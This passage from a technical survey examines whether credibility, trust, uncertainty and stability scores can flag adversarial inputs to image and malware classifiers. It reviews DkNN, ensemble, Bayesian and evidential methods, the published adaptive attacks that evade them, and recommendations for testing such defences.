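The two scores have different scales, so these averages don't prove that credibility is better at separating strange inputs from ordinary ones. Softmax confidence was above 0.8 on almost all clean test images, so its average of 33% is also a large drop. Credibility varies much more on clean images, but an average of 6% is still very low for a p-value.

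They then attacked the underlying networks with FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM, which repeats small FGSM steps within the budget), and Carlini and Wagner's attack at κ = 0. Each cell gives accuracy for the network alone, then for DkNN.

| Data | FGSM | BIM | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27.1%, 54.9% | 0.7%, 16.8% | 0.7%, 94.4% |
| SVHN | 9.3%, 28.6% | 4.7%, 17.9% | 4.7%, 80.5% |
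| Traffic signs | 12.3%, 22.3% | 6.5%, 13.6% | 3.0%, 74.5% |

DkNN recovered the correct label most often when the attack stopped at the decision boundary, since most of the neighbours still came from the original class. It did badly against BIM, which goes beyond the boundary. On traffic signs, most attacked images had a credibility below 0.5, while softmax confidence in the wrong class was often above 0.9 for FGSM and BIM. But a cut-off of 0.5 is not very useful, because up to half of ordinary inputs can also fall below it.

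None of these attacks took the neighbours into account. For an adaptive test, Papernot and McDaniel gave the attacker full knowledge of the training set. The attacker picks a "guide" image from another class, choosing the one whose first-layer representation is closest to the input's. The attacker then alters the input until its first-layer representation matches the guide's as closely as the perturbation limit allows. If the representations match at the first layer, they should also match at later layers.

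This attack changed DkNN's label for 19.6% of MNIST digits at an L-infinity budget of 0.3 and for 70.0% of SVHN images at 0.1. Papernot and McDaniel argued that the successful images had become ambiguous or now showed the digit DkNN predicted. That defence is reasonable for MNIST, where few attacks succeeded, but 70% is a high success rate against a method meant to resist attack, even if some of the SVHN images were ambiguous.

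### Making the neighbour vote differentiable

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) pointed out in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* that the adaptive test made the attacker's task too hard. It had the attacker match one particular image, when it is enough for a large share of the neighbours to come from the wrong class.

The difficulty is that neighbour votes have no useful gradient. A training example either is among the nearest 75 or isn't, so moving the input a tiny distance usually changes no votes at all. Sitawarin and Wagner replaced this all-or-nothing vote with a smooth one. If d is the distance from the input to a training example and η is the usual distance to a 75th neighbour, the example's vote becomes

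1 / (1 + e^(4(d − η))).

This is a sigmoid, the same S-shaped curve that gives the confidence of a two-class model. An example at distance η has half a vote. If it is 0.5 closer it has 0.88 of a vote, and if it is 0.5 further away it has 0.12. The curve slopes everywhere, so gradient descent can find out which way to move the input. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Pick a wrong class close to the input.
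2. From that class, choose the 75 training examples whose first-layer representations are closest to the input's.
3. Change the input, within the budget, to raise the total of these examples' smooth votes over all layers.
4. Check the real DkNN label, which still uses the ordinary vote.

The table compares this attack with Papernot and McDaniel's on MNIST. Mean credibility covers only the attacks that succeeded.

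| Attack | Mean L2 change | Accuracy | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.8% | 0.66 |
| Guide image, L-infinity budget 0.2 | 2.66 | 88.9% | 0.08 |
| Smooth vote, L-infinity budget 0.2 | 3.48 | 17.4% | 0.10 |
| Guide image, L2 budget about 3.5 | 3.44 | 50.0% | 0.14 |
| Smooth vote, L2 budget about 3.5 | 3.38 | 0.6% | 0.38 |
| Smooth vote, small L2 change preferred | 2.16 | 0.0% | 0.05 |

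DkNN therefore failed as a classifier, but credibility did somewhat better as a warning signal, since it was low for most of the attacks with an L-infinity budget. In Sitawarin and Wagner's illustrated example, the first-layer neighbours of an attacked digit still mostly came from the correct class, as the theory predicts, but almost all the last-layer neighbours came from the wrong one.

A system could reject every input with credibility below 0.1. At an L-infinity budget of 0.2, 28% of the adversarial examples would still pass, and at 0.3, where DkNN's accuracy is zero, 43% would. The threshold also reduces accuracy on clean digits from 98.8% to 91.2%, if rejected digits count as errors. Most of the rejected clean digits had been classified correctly, since only 1.2% of all clean digits were misclassified.

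A credibility threshold of 0.1 can reject up to about 10% of clean inputs, and better features or a larger network would not change that. Raising the threshold to stop more attacks also rejects more clean inputs, at a rate known in advance.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *AdvKNN*, came closer to designing an attack that raises credibility than Sitawarin and Wagner, who did not design theirs for that purpose. They trained a small network layer to predict the mix of labels among an input's neighbours, then ran FGSM and BIM through it. On MNIST, this gave a mean credibility of 0.46 with a mean L2 change of 3.0. A credibility threshold of 0.5 caught 71% of one set of their attacked digits but also rejected 47.5% of the clean ones. With BIM, the method lowered DkNN's accuracy to 10.2% on SVHN and 12.9% on a set of clothing pictures, compared with 17.9% and 16.3% for ordinary BIM.

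### Does high credibility require a visible change?

A year later, the same researchers gave a partial defence of credibility. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, improved the attack in three ways. They replaced the sigmoid with a simpler function that falls in a straight line to zero, updated the distance threshold and the chosen examples as the input moved, and started the search from several places. The aim was to find the smallest L2 change that alters the label. They ran it on 100 MNIST digits per model:

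| Model | Mean L2 change needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.40 |
| DkNN on an ordinary network | 1.75 |
| DkNN on an adversarially trained network | 2.46 |
| Adversarially trained network alone | 2.83 |

By this measure, DkNN makes an ordinary network a little more robust and seems to make one trained on attacked images somewhat less robust. The comparison isn't exact, because the networks without DkNN were attacked with Carlini and Wagner's method.

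These small attacks all had very low credibility. Sitawarin and Wagner then accepted an attacked digit only if nearly all of its neighbours came from the wrong class. The mean change rose to 3.39 for a credibility of at least 0.275, and to 4.03 for a credibility of 1. They judged changes of this size clearly visible, with recognisable features of the wrong digit. They concluded that credibility might be a good filter against L2 attacks on MNIST, though a better attack might prove them wrong.

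A credibility threshold near 0.275 roughly doubles the change an attacker has to make, from 1.75 to 3.39. It would also reject up to about 27% of clean digits, which is a high rejection rate for digit recognition.

The three sets of results are closer than they first appear. The 2019 attack reached a mean credibility of 0.38 with an L2 change of about 3.4, and Li and colleagues reached 0.46 with 3.0. The remaining disagreement is about whether a change of 3.0 to 3.4 counts as small. A change of 3.4 spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit is 0.12 per pixel, which leaves the digit readable. The same total concentrated on a few strokes can close the top of a 4 and turn it into something like a 9, in which case the "wrong" label may not be an error.

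MNIST is an unusually favourable test because digits of different classes are far apart and the background is plain black. Papernot and McDaniel's own attack was much more successful on SVHN, with a smaller perturbation budget. These attacks also date from 2018 to 2020 and targeted small networks. Modern image models have much richer representations, which might make neighbours more informative but might equally give an attacker more room to choose those neighbours.

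### The trust score

Another way to use training data is to compare distances. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a trust score that works with any classifier:

1. For each class, discard a chosen share of the training examples in the sparsest regions, since these may be outliers or labelling mistakes.
2. Measure the distance from the new input to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class.
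3. Measure the distance to the nearest remaining example of any other class.
4. Divide the second distance by the first.

If the nearest example of the predicted class is at distance 2 and the nearest example of another class is at distance 6, the trust score is 3. A score below 1 means another class is closer than the predicted one, which suggests a mistake.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about how the classes are distributed, a classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier when its trust score is high and probably disagrees when the score is low. Agreement does not guarantee a correct prediction, because even the best possible classifier makes errors where classes overlap, and the trust score may not reveal them.

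In experiments, the score identified correct predictions better than the model's own confidence when the data had a low or moderate number of dimensions. High-dimensional data such as images were harder, and the result depended on the representation used to measure distance. Later layers generally worked better, but this is a problem under attack because an altered image already resembles the wrong class in those layers.

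The trust score has other weaknesses compared with credibility. It is a ratio, so an input at distances of 20 and 60 gets the same score as one at 2 and 6, even though it is ten times as far away. It is also not a p-value, so a threshold doesn't come with a known rate of false alarms. It should also be easier to manipulate than a neighbour count, because distances change smoothly as the input moves, so an attacker doesn't need a sigmoid to get a gradient.

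### Credibility in malware detection

Attackers deliberately change their malware, and over time it becomes less like the examples in a detector's training set. This is called concept drift, and it lowers the detector's accuracy without warning. *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) uses conformal scores to detect this drift. It computes the credibility of each verdict and sets aside programs that fit neither the known malware nor the known harmless software.

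*Transcending Transcend* (Barbero and colleagues, 2020) develops the approach further and describes its purpose as rejection, in which the system holds likely misclassifications in quarantine until an expert has examined them. The paper reports that the new versions matched or surpassed the original with much less computation, outperformed other methods and worked on several kinds of malware.

This is better evidence of practical use than tests on digits, but drift is easier to detect than a white-box attack. Most malware authors try to evade detectors in general rather than compute the gradient of one system's credibility score. A program that has drifted may look unusual to the detector, but an attacker can optimise a program against the score so that it looks ordinary.

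How well credibility holds up under attack also depends on the nonconformity score. With a linear support vector machine, the score can be based on distance from the surface that separates malware from harmless programs. The further a program lies on the harmless side, the better it fits the "harmless" class. An attacker who alters malware so that it lies far on the harmless side therefore gets it misclassified with high credibility. The same method raises a linear model's confidence. The attacker's main limit is that the altered program must still run and do its damage.

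### A credibility threshold is a detector

A system that rejects inputs with low credibility is an attack detector, and such detectors have a poor record. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten of them and evaded them all. Some used a second neural network to recognise attacked images, and others relied on statistical tests, blurring or random changes to the network.

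Carlini and Wagner distinguished three attackers. One doesn't know that the detector exists, one knows everything about it, and one knows how it works but not its parameters or exact training data. Several detectors failed even against the first. One that examined a network's inner layers had caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10, but against their attack it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images.

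The table gives the mean L2 change that the fully informed attacker needed to produce a chosen wrong label without being caught.

| Detector | Data | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for attacked images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Detector on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Random dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
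| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |

Attackers also had to change CIFAR-10 images about five times as much to fool the detector based on dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, but the altered images still looked normal.

Kernel density is the closest relative of DkNN. It takes the representation at the last hidden layer and measures how near the input lies to the training examples of the predicted class:

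K(x) = average over those examples s of exp(−‖f(x) − f(s)‖² / σ²),

where f is the representation and σ sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. Carlini and Wagner call it in effect a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses a network's features. To evade it, they added a penalty to their usual attack:

max(−log K(x) − τ, 0).

The threshold τ is the median of −log K on the training set. The penalty disappears once the attacked image looks more typical than half the training examples, so it no longer pushes the search toward even more typical images. An attacker could target a credibility threshold in the same way by replacing K with a smooth version of the neighbour count.

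On MNIST, the kernel density detector nearly doubled the change needed for a successful attack, to the point where people could begin to notice it. An attacker with only 5% of the training data did equally well. On CIFAR-10, the detector was useless even against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. In 80% of cases, the altered image had a higher density score than the original. An attack that moves an image well into the wrong class can make it more typical of that class than the original was of its own.

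Unlike kernel density, DkNN includes the early layers, where an altered image still resembles its true class. That should make it harder to evade, and the MNIST results are consistent with this. But given Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 result, success on digits may not carry over to photographs. They recommend testing detectors on more than MNIST, against attacks designed for them, and reporting the share of attacks caught when 1% of clean inputs raise a false alarm. For credibility, that means a threshold of about 0.01, and a threshold of 0.1 already let 28% of attacks through.

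### Robust detection implies robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that if computing time is unlimited, detecting that an image has been altered is easier than identifying what it originally showed by at most a factor of two in the perturbation budget.

Call a detector robust at an image x with budget ε if it accepts x with the correct label and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that never rejects. Given an input x′ that an attacker has moved up to ε/2 from x:

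1. Run the detector on x′. If it accepts, use its label.
2. If it rejects, search all inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and use that label.

The search always succeeds, because the detector accepts the original image x, which lies within ε/2 of x′. If the search finds a different input first, that input is also within ε/2 of x′ and therefore within ε of x, where any label the detector accepts must be correct. So a detector that is robust at ε gives a classifier that is robust at ε/2, on at least as large a share of images.

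The second step is far too slow for a real network, so this method doesn't produce a usable classifier, but it is useful for checking published claims. Researchers have found no way to make classifiers much more robust just by using more computing time on each prediction, and the evidence suggests that training data is the main limit. If a detector's results imply a classifier far better than any known one, it is therefore more likely that the detector was tested against a weak attack than that it is a breakthrough.

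Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 failed it. One had a reported accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 2.9, counting rejected attacks as correct. That result implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at half the budget, 1.45, where the best classifier known at the time reached 30%. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks.

For methods with mathematical guarantees, the results closely match the factor of two. The best certified classifier that Tramèr considered was provably correct on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 4/255, and a certified detector achieved 37% at twice that budget, 8/255.

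The theorem doesn't rule out a good credibility score, and DkNN's results on MNIST are too modest to fail the check. With a threshold of 0.1, DkNN rejects or mislabels about 9% of clean digits, and it accepts a wrong label on about 23% of digits under Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.2. Depending on how much these groups overlap, DkNN is robust to this attack on between 68% and 77% of digits, and a stronger attack could lower that. An adversarially trained classifier in Tramèr's comparison was 94% accurate at a larger budget of 0.25, without rejecting anything.

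## Do ensembles and Bayesian methods notice a perturbed input?

A system can also check an input by comparing the answers of several models. Suppose someone trains five networks on the same photographs, each from a different random starting point. The networks will tend to give the same answers on images like those photographs but may differ on others. If an attack makes an image unlike the training photographs, the networks should disagree about it, which would serve as a warning. Ensembles help with accidental changes. In Ovadia and colleagues' tests, they stayed better calibrated than single networks on corrupted photographs. But an attacker can search for a change that misleads all five networks in the same way.

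### Four sources of an uncertainty score

A deep ensemble is a group of separately trained networks. It averages their softmax probabilities and also measures how much the outputs vary between networks.

Engineers normally use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, only during training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on afterward and runs the same input through the network many times, so a single network produces varied outputs. *Uncertainty-Aware and Explainable Ensemble Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) combines Monte Carlo dropout with an ensemble of three networks. Each photograph goes through each network 20 times, which gives 60 sets of probabilities.

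A Bayesian neural network treats its weights θ as uncertain. It starts from a prior distribution over the weights and updates it with the training data D to get a posterior distribution. The prediction is an average over all possible weights, each counted by its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a neural network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo approximates it by drawing samples from the posterior, which is accurate but practical only for small networks. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the weights of a trained network. Researchers often regard dropout and ensembles as rough approximations of the same integral.

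Evidential networks estimate uncertainty in one pass. For each class k, the network outputs a positive number α_k, which works like a count of examples seen for that class. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of class probabilities. The predicted probability of class k is α_k/α_0, where α_0 is the sum of all the α values. Outputs of 90, 5 and 5 give the first class a probability of 0.9, and so do outputs of 9, 0.5 and 0.5, but the second set represents a tenth of the evidence. A low α_0 therefore means high uncertainty even when one class has a high predicted probability.

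### Entropy and its two parts

Predictive entropy measures how spread out the final probabilities are:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k.

The entropy of a prediction is 0 when one class has all the probability and ln K when K classes share it equally, which is 0.69 for two classes and 2.30 for ten.

For a set of models, the entropy of the average prediction splits into two parts. One is the average entropy of the individual predictions. It represents uncertainty from noisy data (aleatoric uncertainty), such as a badly written digit that could be a 4 or a 9. The remainder, called the mutual information, measures disagreement among the models. It represents uncertainty from limited knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), which more training data could reduce. Two models and two classes are enough to show the difference:

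| Probability each model gives the first class | Total entropy | From noisy data | From disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

The defender hopes an attacked image will produce the second row, but the attacker wants the third, where both models are confident in the same wrong class.

### Studies in which uncertainty rises

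In *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 to sort simulated images of munitions into four classes. They ran each test image through the network 100 times with dropout on and used the variance of the outputs as the uncertainty score. The table gives the results for one image, which the network misclassified after every attack.

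| Attack | Budget | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.222 |
| FGSM | 0.001 | 0.278 |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 0.434 |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 0.555 |
| PGD | 0.02 | 2.454 |
| PGD | 0.03 | 5.614 |

The increase is large, but one image can't show how often it happens. A correctly classified noisy training image had a variance of 0.839, so a threshold low enough to catch the FGSM attacks would also have flagged that image.

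The PGD variances probably describe raw logits, because the variances of four class probabilities can't add up to more than 0.75. Dropout changes large logits more than small ones, and PGD tends to make the wrong class's logit large. A variance of 5.6 is a standard deviation of 2.4, so if the wrong class's logit led by 15, that class would still have a probability close to 1 in all 100 passes, and the softmax outputs would barely differ.

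In *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2025) also report a "sharp rise" in dropout uncertainty when they attacked a facial-attribute classifier. They give no uncertainty figures, but report that PGD reduced accuracy from 89.7% to zero.

Uncertainty also rises under perturbation with other methods and kinds of data. In *AEGIS* (2026), an evidential classifier had higher entropy on attacked images (1.12 under FGSM and 1.45 under PGD) than on clean ones. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) found that dropout uncertainty rose when false points appeared in laser scanner data. Those points were spread evenly over the scene, and their positions were not optimised against the model.

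*Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful figures because it also reports false alarms. FGSM and PGD reduced the accuracy of its detector of AI-generated images from 99.8% to between 35% and 51%. A score that combined dropout entropy with several other measures rejected about 61% of the successful attacks, but it also rejected about a third of correct predictions on clean images. A score that rejects most inputs will also reject many attacks, so false alarms matter when judging a filter. Dropout entropy alone was unusable because it rejected 74% of correctly classified natural photographs and 84% of correctly classified AI images.

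The best result came from a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that becomes less certain as an input moves away from the training examples. It rejected up to 80% of successful attacks and only 2% to 4% of correct predictions on clean images. But FGSM and PGD are designed only to change the predicted label, and no attack in these studies was designed to keep the uncertainty low as well.

### Why uncertainty first rises and then falls

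*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes two stages in an attack on the label. As the image approaches the decision boundary, some models switch to the wrong class before others, so the models disagree more. If the attack continues, the rest switch too, and all of them become more confident in the same wrong answer.

For example, suppose five copies of the two-class linear model, with slightly different weights, have z values of 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 on a clean image, and one perturbation lowers all five values by the same amount.

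| Change in z | Average probability of the correct class | Total entropy | Part from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.026 |
| −2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.057 |
| −4 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.026 |
| −8 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

At a shift of −2, the attack reaches the decision boundary and uncertainty peaks. At −4, the label is wrong, but both scores are back to their values on the clean image. At −8, the ensemble is far more certain of the wrong label than it was of the right one on the clean image. With weights the size of those in the earlier example, these three shifts require changing each input value by about 3.3/255, 6.6/255 and 13.3/255.

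A study can therefore correctly report that its attack raises uncertainty, while a stronger attack on the same model lowers it. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, saw both effects in tests of four Dirichlet models on CIFAR-10. They used PGD to attack only the label, and measured how well uncertainty separated attacked images from clean ones by the area under the precision–recall curve. With equal numbers of attacked and clean images, guessing gives 50%, and ranking every attacked image as more certain than every clean one gives about 31%. PostNet, which estimates how densely the training data fill each region, scored 66.9% at an L2 budget of 0.2, 42.1% at 0.5 and 31.2% at 4.

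PostNet did much better on one set of sensor readings from electric motors, where it separated large attacks almost perfectly (99.0% at a budget of 4) but scored only 36.9% at a budget of 0.5.

An attack can reach the second stage with a very small budget. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) attacked CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions, on 16 data sets. Label attacks with a budget of 1/255 and 100 steps lowered CLIP's entropy on most of them. *AEGIS* is an exception, with higher entropy under PGD than under the weaker FGSM.

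### Bayesian networks under stronger label attacks

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct comparison of weak and strong attacks in *Attacking Bayes*. They mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones at rates from 0% to 99%, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images across those rates. If the network classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked one wrongly, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection scores 50%, and a detector that rejects all the clean images first scores 12.5%.

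They used FGSM, 40 steps of PGD, and their own attack, PGD+. This attack uses 40 steps to change the predicted label and another 40 to lower the entropy, all within the original perturbation budget. The attacker can use the network's prediction on the clean image instead of the true label.

| Data and method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
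| MNIST, dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, variational inference | 82.4% | 19.8% | 19.9% |

Testing with FGSM alone makes uncertainty look like a good detector, although part of its high score comes from attacked images that the networks still classified correctly. Under PGD, most of the methods rejected clean images before attacked ones, even though PGD isn't designed to reduce uncertainty. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo performed best and stayed above chance on MNIST, but it doesn't scale to large networks. Feng and colleagues also found no benefit in using the disagreement part of the entropy instead of the total.

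Earlier papers had reported that Bayesian networks also resist attacks on the label. Feng and colleagues examined the code behind several of these claims and found mistakes in the attacks. One network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had a reported accuracy of 97.0% on MNIST digits attacked with PGD. Its accuracy fell to 2.2% when they corrected the attack. The original code had applied the softmax twice and averaged the gradients of the sampled networks instead of computing the gradient for their average prediction. Very large logits had also made many gradients vanish, the same problem that made defensive distillation look secure.

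Testing a model with attacks made for a different one can have a similar effect. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, found Bayesian networks significantly more robust than an ordinary one, but they generated the attacks on an ordinary network. Their test measures how well those attacks transfer, not how well a Bayesian network withstands attacks made for it.

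### Attacks aimed at the score

An attacker who knows that a system monitors uncertainty can include low uncertainty in the attack's objective. Carlini and Wagner used this approach against the dropout detector mentioned in the previous section. Ledda and colleagues recount that the detector had caught 96% of earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 with a 1% false alarm rate, but attacks that also lowered the dropout variance evaded it 98% of the time. Another early attack, on Gaussian processes, raised the probability of a wrong class above 95% while keeping uncertainty no higher than on the original image. Yumlembam and colleagues did not test their Gaussian process against such an attack.

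Ledda and colleagues tried only to lower uncertainty, without requiring the attack to change the label. They tested dropout networks and ensembles of five on CIFAR-10, using PGD with 150 steps and perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. One attack minimised the variance of the predictions. Another, the stabilizing attack, pushed every prediction towards the class that already scored highest. The stabilizing attack worked better, and neither attack reduced accuracy. At 8/255, the attacks reduced the variance to around 10⁻⁴ for networks trained with dropout and 10⁻⁶ for ensembles. A likely reason is that an attacker has to make only five fixed networks agree in an ensemble, while dropout creates a new network on every pass. Ledda and colleagues suggest that a larger ensemble might be more robust, but it would need more computation.

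They also mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, which the networks had not been trained to recognise. Without an attack, uncertainty identified the unfamiliar images well. As the attack was allowed to alter the unfamiliar images more, the system began to reject the familiar ones first. Galil and El-Yaniv's ACE, which makes networks more confident in their wrong predictions than in their right ones, also defeats ensembles and dropout.

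Kopetzki and colleagues used attacks that either raised the models' uncertainty on CIFAR-10 images, which the models were trained to classify, or lowered it on unfamiliar photographs of house numbers. The table shows how well uncertainty separated the two sets, again measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. Chance level depends on the proportion of images from each set, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. EvNet is the basic evidential network, PriorNet also trains on unfamiliar images, and DDNet condenses an ensemble into a single network.

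| Model | No attack | Raised on familiar, budget 0.5 | Lowered on unfamiliar, budget 0.5 | Raised on familiar, budget 2 | Lowered on unfamiliar, budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 81.8% | 22.4% | 23.3% | 16.9% | 19.8% |
| PriorNet | 54.4% | 17.9% | 19.5% | 15.4% | 15.7% |
| DDNet | 82.8% | 28.9% | 20.8% | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| EvNet | 80.3% | 21.7% | 34.6% | 16.5% | 23.9% |

Lowering uncertainty was somewhat harder for three of the four models, and clearly harder only for EvNet. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) adds adversarial training to evidential networks, an approach covered in the section on training.

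*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* found a clearer difference between raising and lowering entropy. The target was a Bayesian network with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, trained on MNIST with variational inference. Without an attack, its entropy was low on digits and high on the letters of NotMNIST. The attackers raised the entropy of digits by moving the average prediction towards equal probabilities for all ten classes, and lowered the entropy of letters by moving it towards a single class. Perturbations with an L2 norm of at most 0.5 made the entropy of digits nearly useless for recognising unfamiliar inputs. Lowering the entropy of letters was harder, but the same limit still allowed attacks that nearly removed the difference between letters and digits. An L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over 784 pixels is less than 5/255 per pixel.

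Raising uncertainty may be easier than lowering it because there are more ways to do it. The attacker can move an image towards any decision boundary or make the sampled networks disagree, whereas low uncertainty requires nearly all the networks to be confident in the same class.

The original hope is justified for one model in the same paper, Bayesian linear regression with two independent inputs. Its uncertainty about the fitted line grows only as a point moves away from the training data. A perturbation of length 1, which is one standard deviation of each input, could not quadruple the predictive variance at a typical point. When the two inputs had a correlation of about 0.98, attacks did raise the variance, even with 1,000 training examples. Such data contain little information about what happens when one input changes without the other, so a small perturbation can move a point away from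 the training data. Neighbouring pixels are also strongly correlated, which may be one reason why small changes to an image affect uncertainty so much.

### What a test of uncertainty must include

Rising uncertainty counts as protection only if it still rises when the attacker tries to prevent it. Feng and colleagues' recommendations and the experiments above suggest these minimum requirements:

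1. Attack the label and the score together, within one budget. The attack must continue after the label changes and keep the wrong prediction with the lowest uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues found that keeping the first successful example instead made label attacks look much less effective at reducing uncertainty.
2. Attack the score alone, in both directions. Raising it on familiar inputs tests whether an attacker can flood the reviewers with good predictions, and lowering it on unfamiliar ones tests whether bad predictions get through.
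3. Attack the average prediction of the actual system. For a dropout network, this means leaving dropout on and averaging over several passes at every step.
4. Set the rejection threshold on clean data, and report both the share of clean inputs it rejects and the share of successful attacks it accepts, over many images.
5. Increase the budget until the model fails. If a very large perturbation still has no effect, the attack is probably faulty.

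*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) partly meets this standard by testing Bayesian networks against ordinary PGD, PGD+ and a version of PGD that raises entropy.

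## Can a prediction's stability under small changes serve as its credibility score?

Ensembles and Bayesian methods compare the answers that several models give to one input. A system can also keep the model fixed, change the input slightly and see whether the answer holds. Some researchers have proposed this as a general credibility score, on the principle that a prediction is only as trustworthy as it is stable. ("Credibility" has its everyday meaning in this section, not the conformal one.)

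The principle combines two claims, that an unstable prediction deserves less trust than its confidence suggests and that a stable one deserves more. *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (2018) makes both claims, on the hypothesis that correct decisions survive natural changes to an image and wrong ones are less stable. But a test can detect bad predictions without confirming good ones, so each claim needs its own evidence.

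### Three measures of stability

Stability can mean at least three things:

- **Distance to a label change.** This is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. An attack can only show that the distance is no larger than the perturbation it found.
- **Share of noisy copies that keep the label.** This is cheap and needs no gradients, but random samples can miss adversarial examples very close to the input.
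- **Movement of the scores.** This measures how far the logits or probabilities shift, even if the label stays the same. The 2018 paper compares the network's output before and after a transformation, and found that logits worked better than probabilities.

In a two-class linear model, all three measures rank inputs the same way confidence does. The table uses the earlier model with 3,072 input features and Gaussian noise of σ = 0.31, which typically shifts z by 0.86.

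| z | Confidence | Change per value that flips the label | Noisy copies that keep the label | Confidence lost when z falls by 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.8/255 | 72% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 3.3/255 | 99% | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 8.3/255 | over 99.9% | 0.01 |

In a deep network, a prediction's stability can add information beyond its confidence because the margin falls faster around some images than around others. The distance to a label change is roughly the margin divided by the rate at which it falls. With two classes, two images that both have a margin of 5 get the same confidence. If the margin falls by 3 per unit of L2 distance near one image and by 30 near the other, their labels change at distances of about 1.7 and 0.17. A stability score is useful if predictions are wrong more often than their confidence implies where the margin falls quickly.

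### Easily attacked images are less well calibrated

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, looked for this pattern in three ordinary networks with accuracies of 91.4% on CIFAR-10, 79.2% on CIFAR-100 and 77.7% on ImageNet. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack to estimate each test image's L2 distance to a change in predicted label, ranked the images by that distance and split them into ten equal groups.

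Both accuracy and confidence rose with distance. Confidence exceeded accuracy in every group, but the gap was generally widest among the images easiest to attack, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was close to zero among the hardest. ImageNet was a partial exception, because its most easily attacked group was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's larger training set may have reduced overfitting.

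They also trained each network several times and compared the predicted probabilities. These varied much more for easily attacked images, so the score for such an image depends partly on randomness in one training run.

The results support both halves of the claim on clean images, but only as group averages. They don't show that distance adds information beyond confidence. Easily attacked images also had lower confidence, so sorting by confidence alone might have produced a similar pattern. A stricter test would compare images with the same confidence but different distances.

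Distance is more useful than confidence on the training set, where a large network may be almost 100% confident about every example. Qin and colleagues divided the training examples into ten groups by distance and gave each group its own target probability for the correct class. If validation images at the same level of robustness had 95% confidence and 85% accuracy, the method lowered the target in proportion to the 10-point gap. This improved calibration more than earlier forms of label smoothing, which also train towards targets below 1, and the advantage was largest on shifted data.

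### Does stability find errors that confidence misses?

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested a consistency score based on how predictions respond to small harmless changes. On clean images, the score was on average worse than softmax confidence at detecting errors in every family of models tested. The paper recommends using confidence or the margin to detect these errors, and treats adversarial inputs as a separate case.

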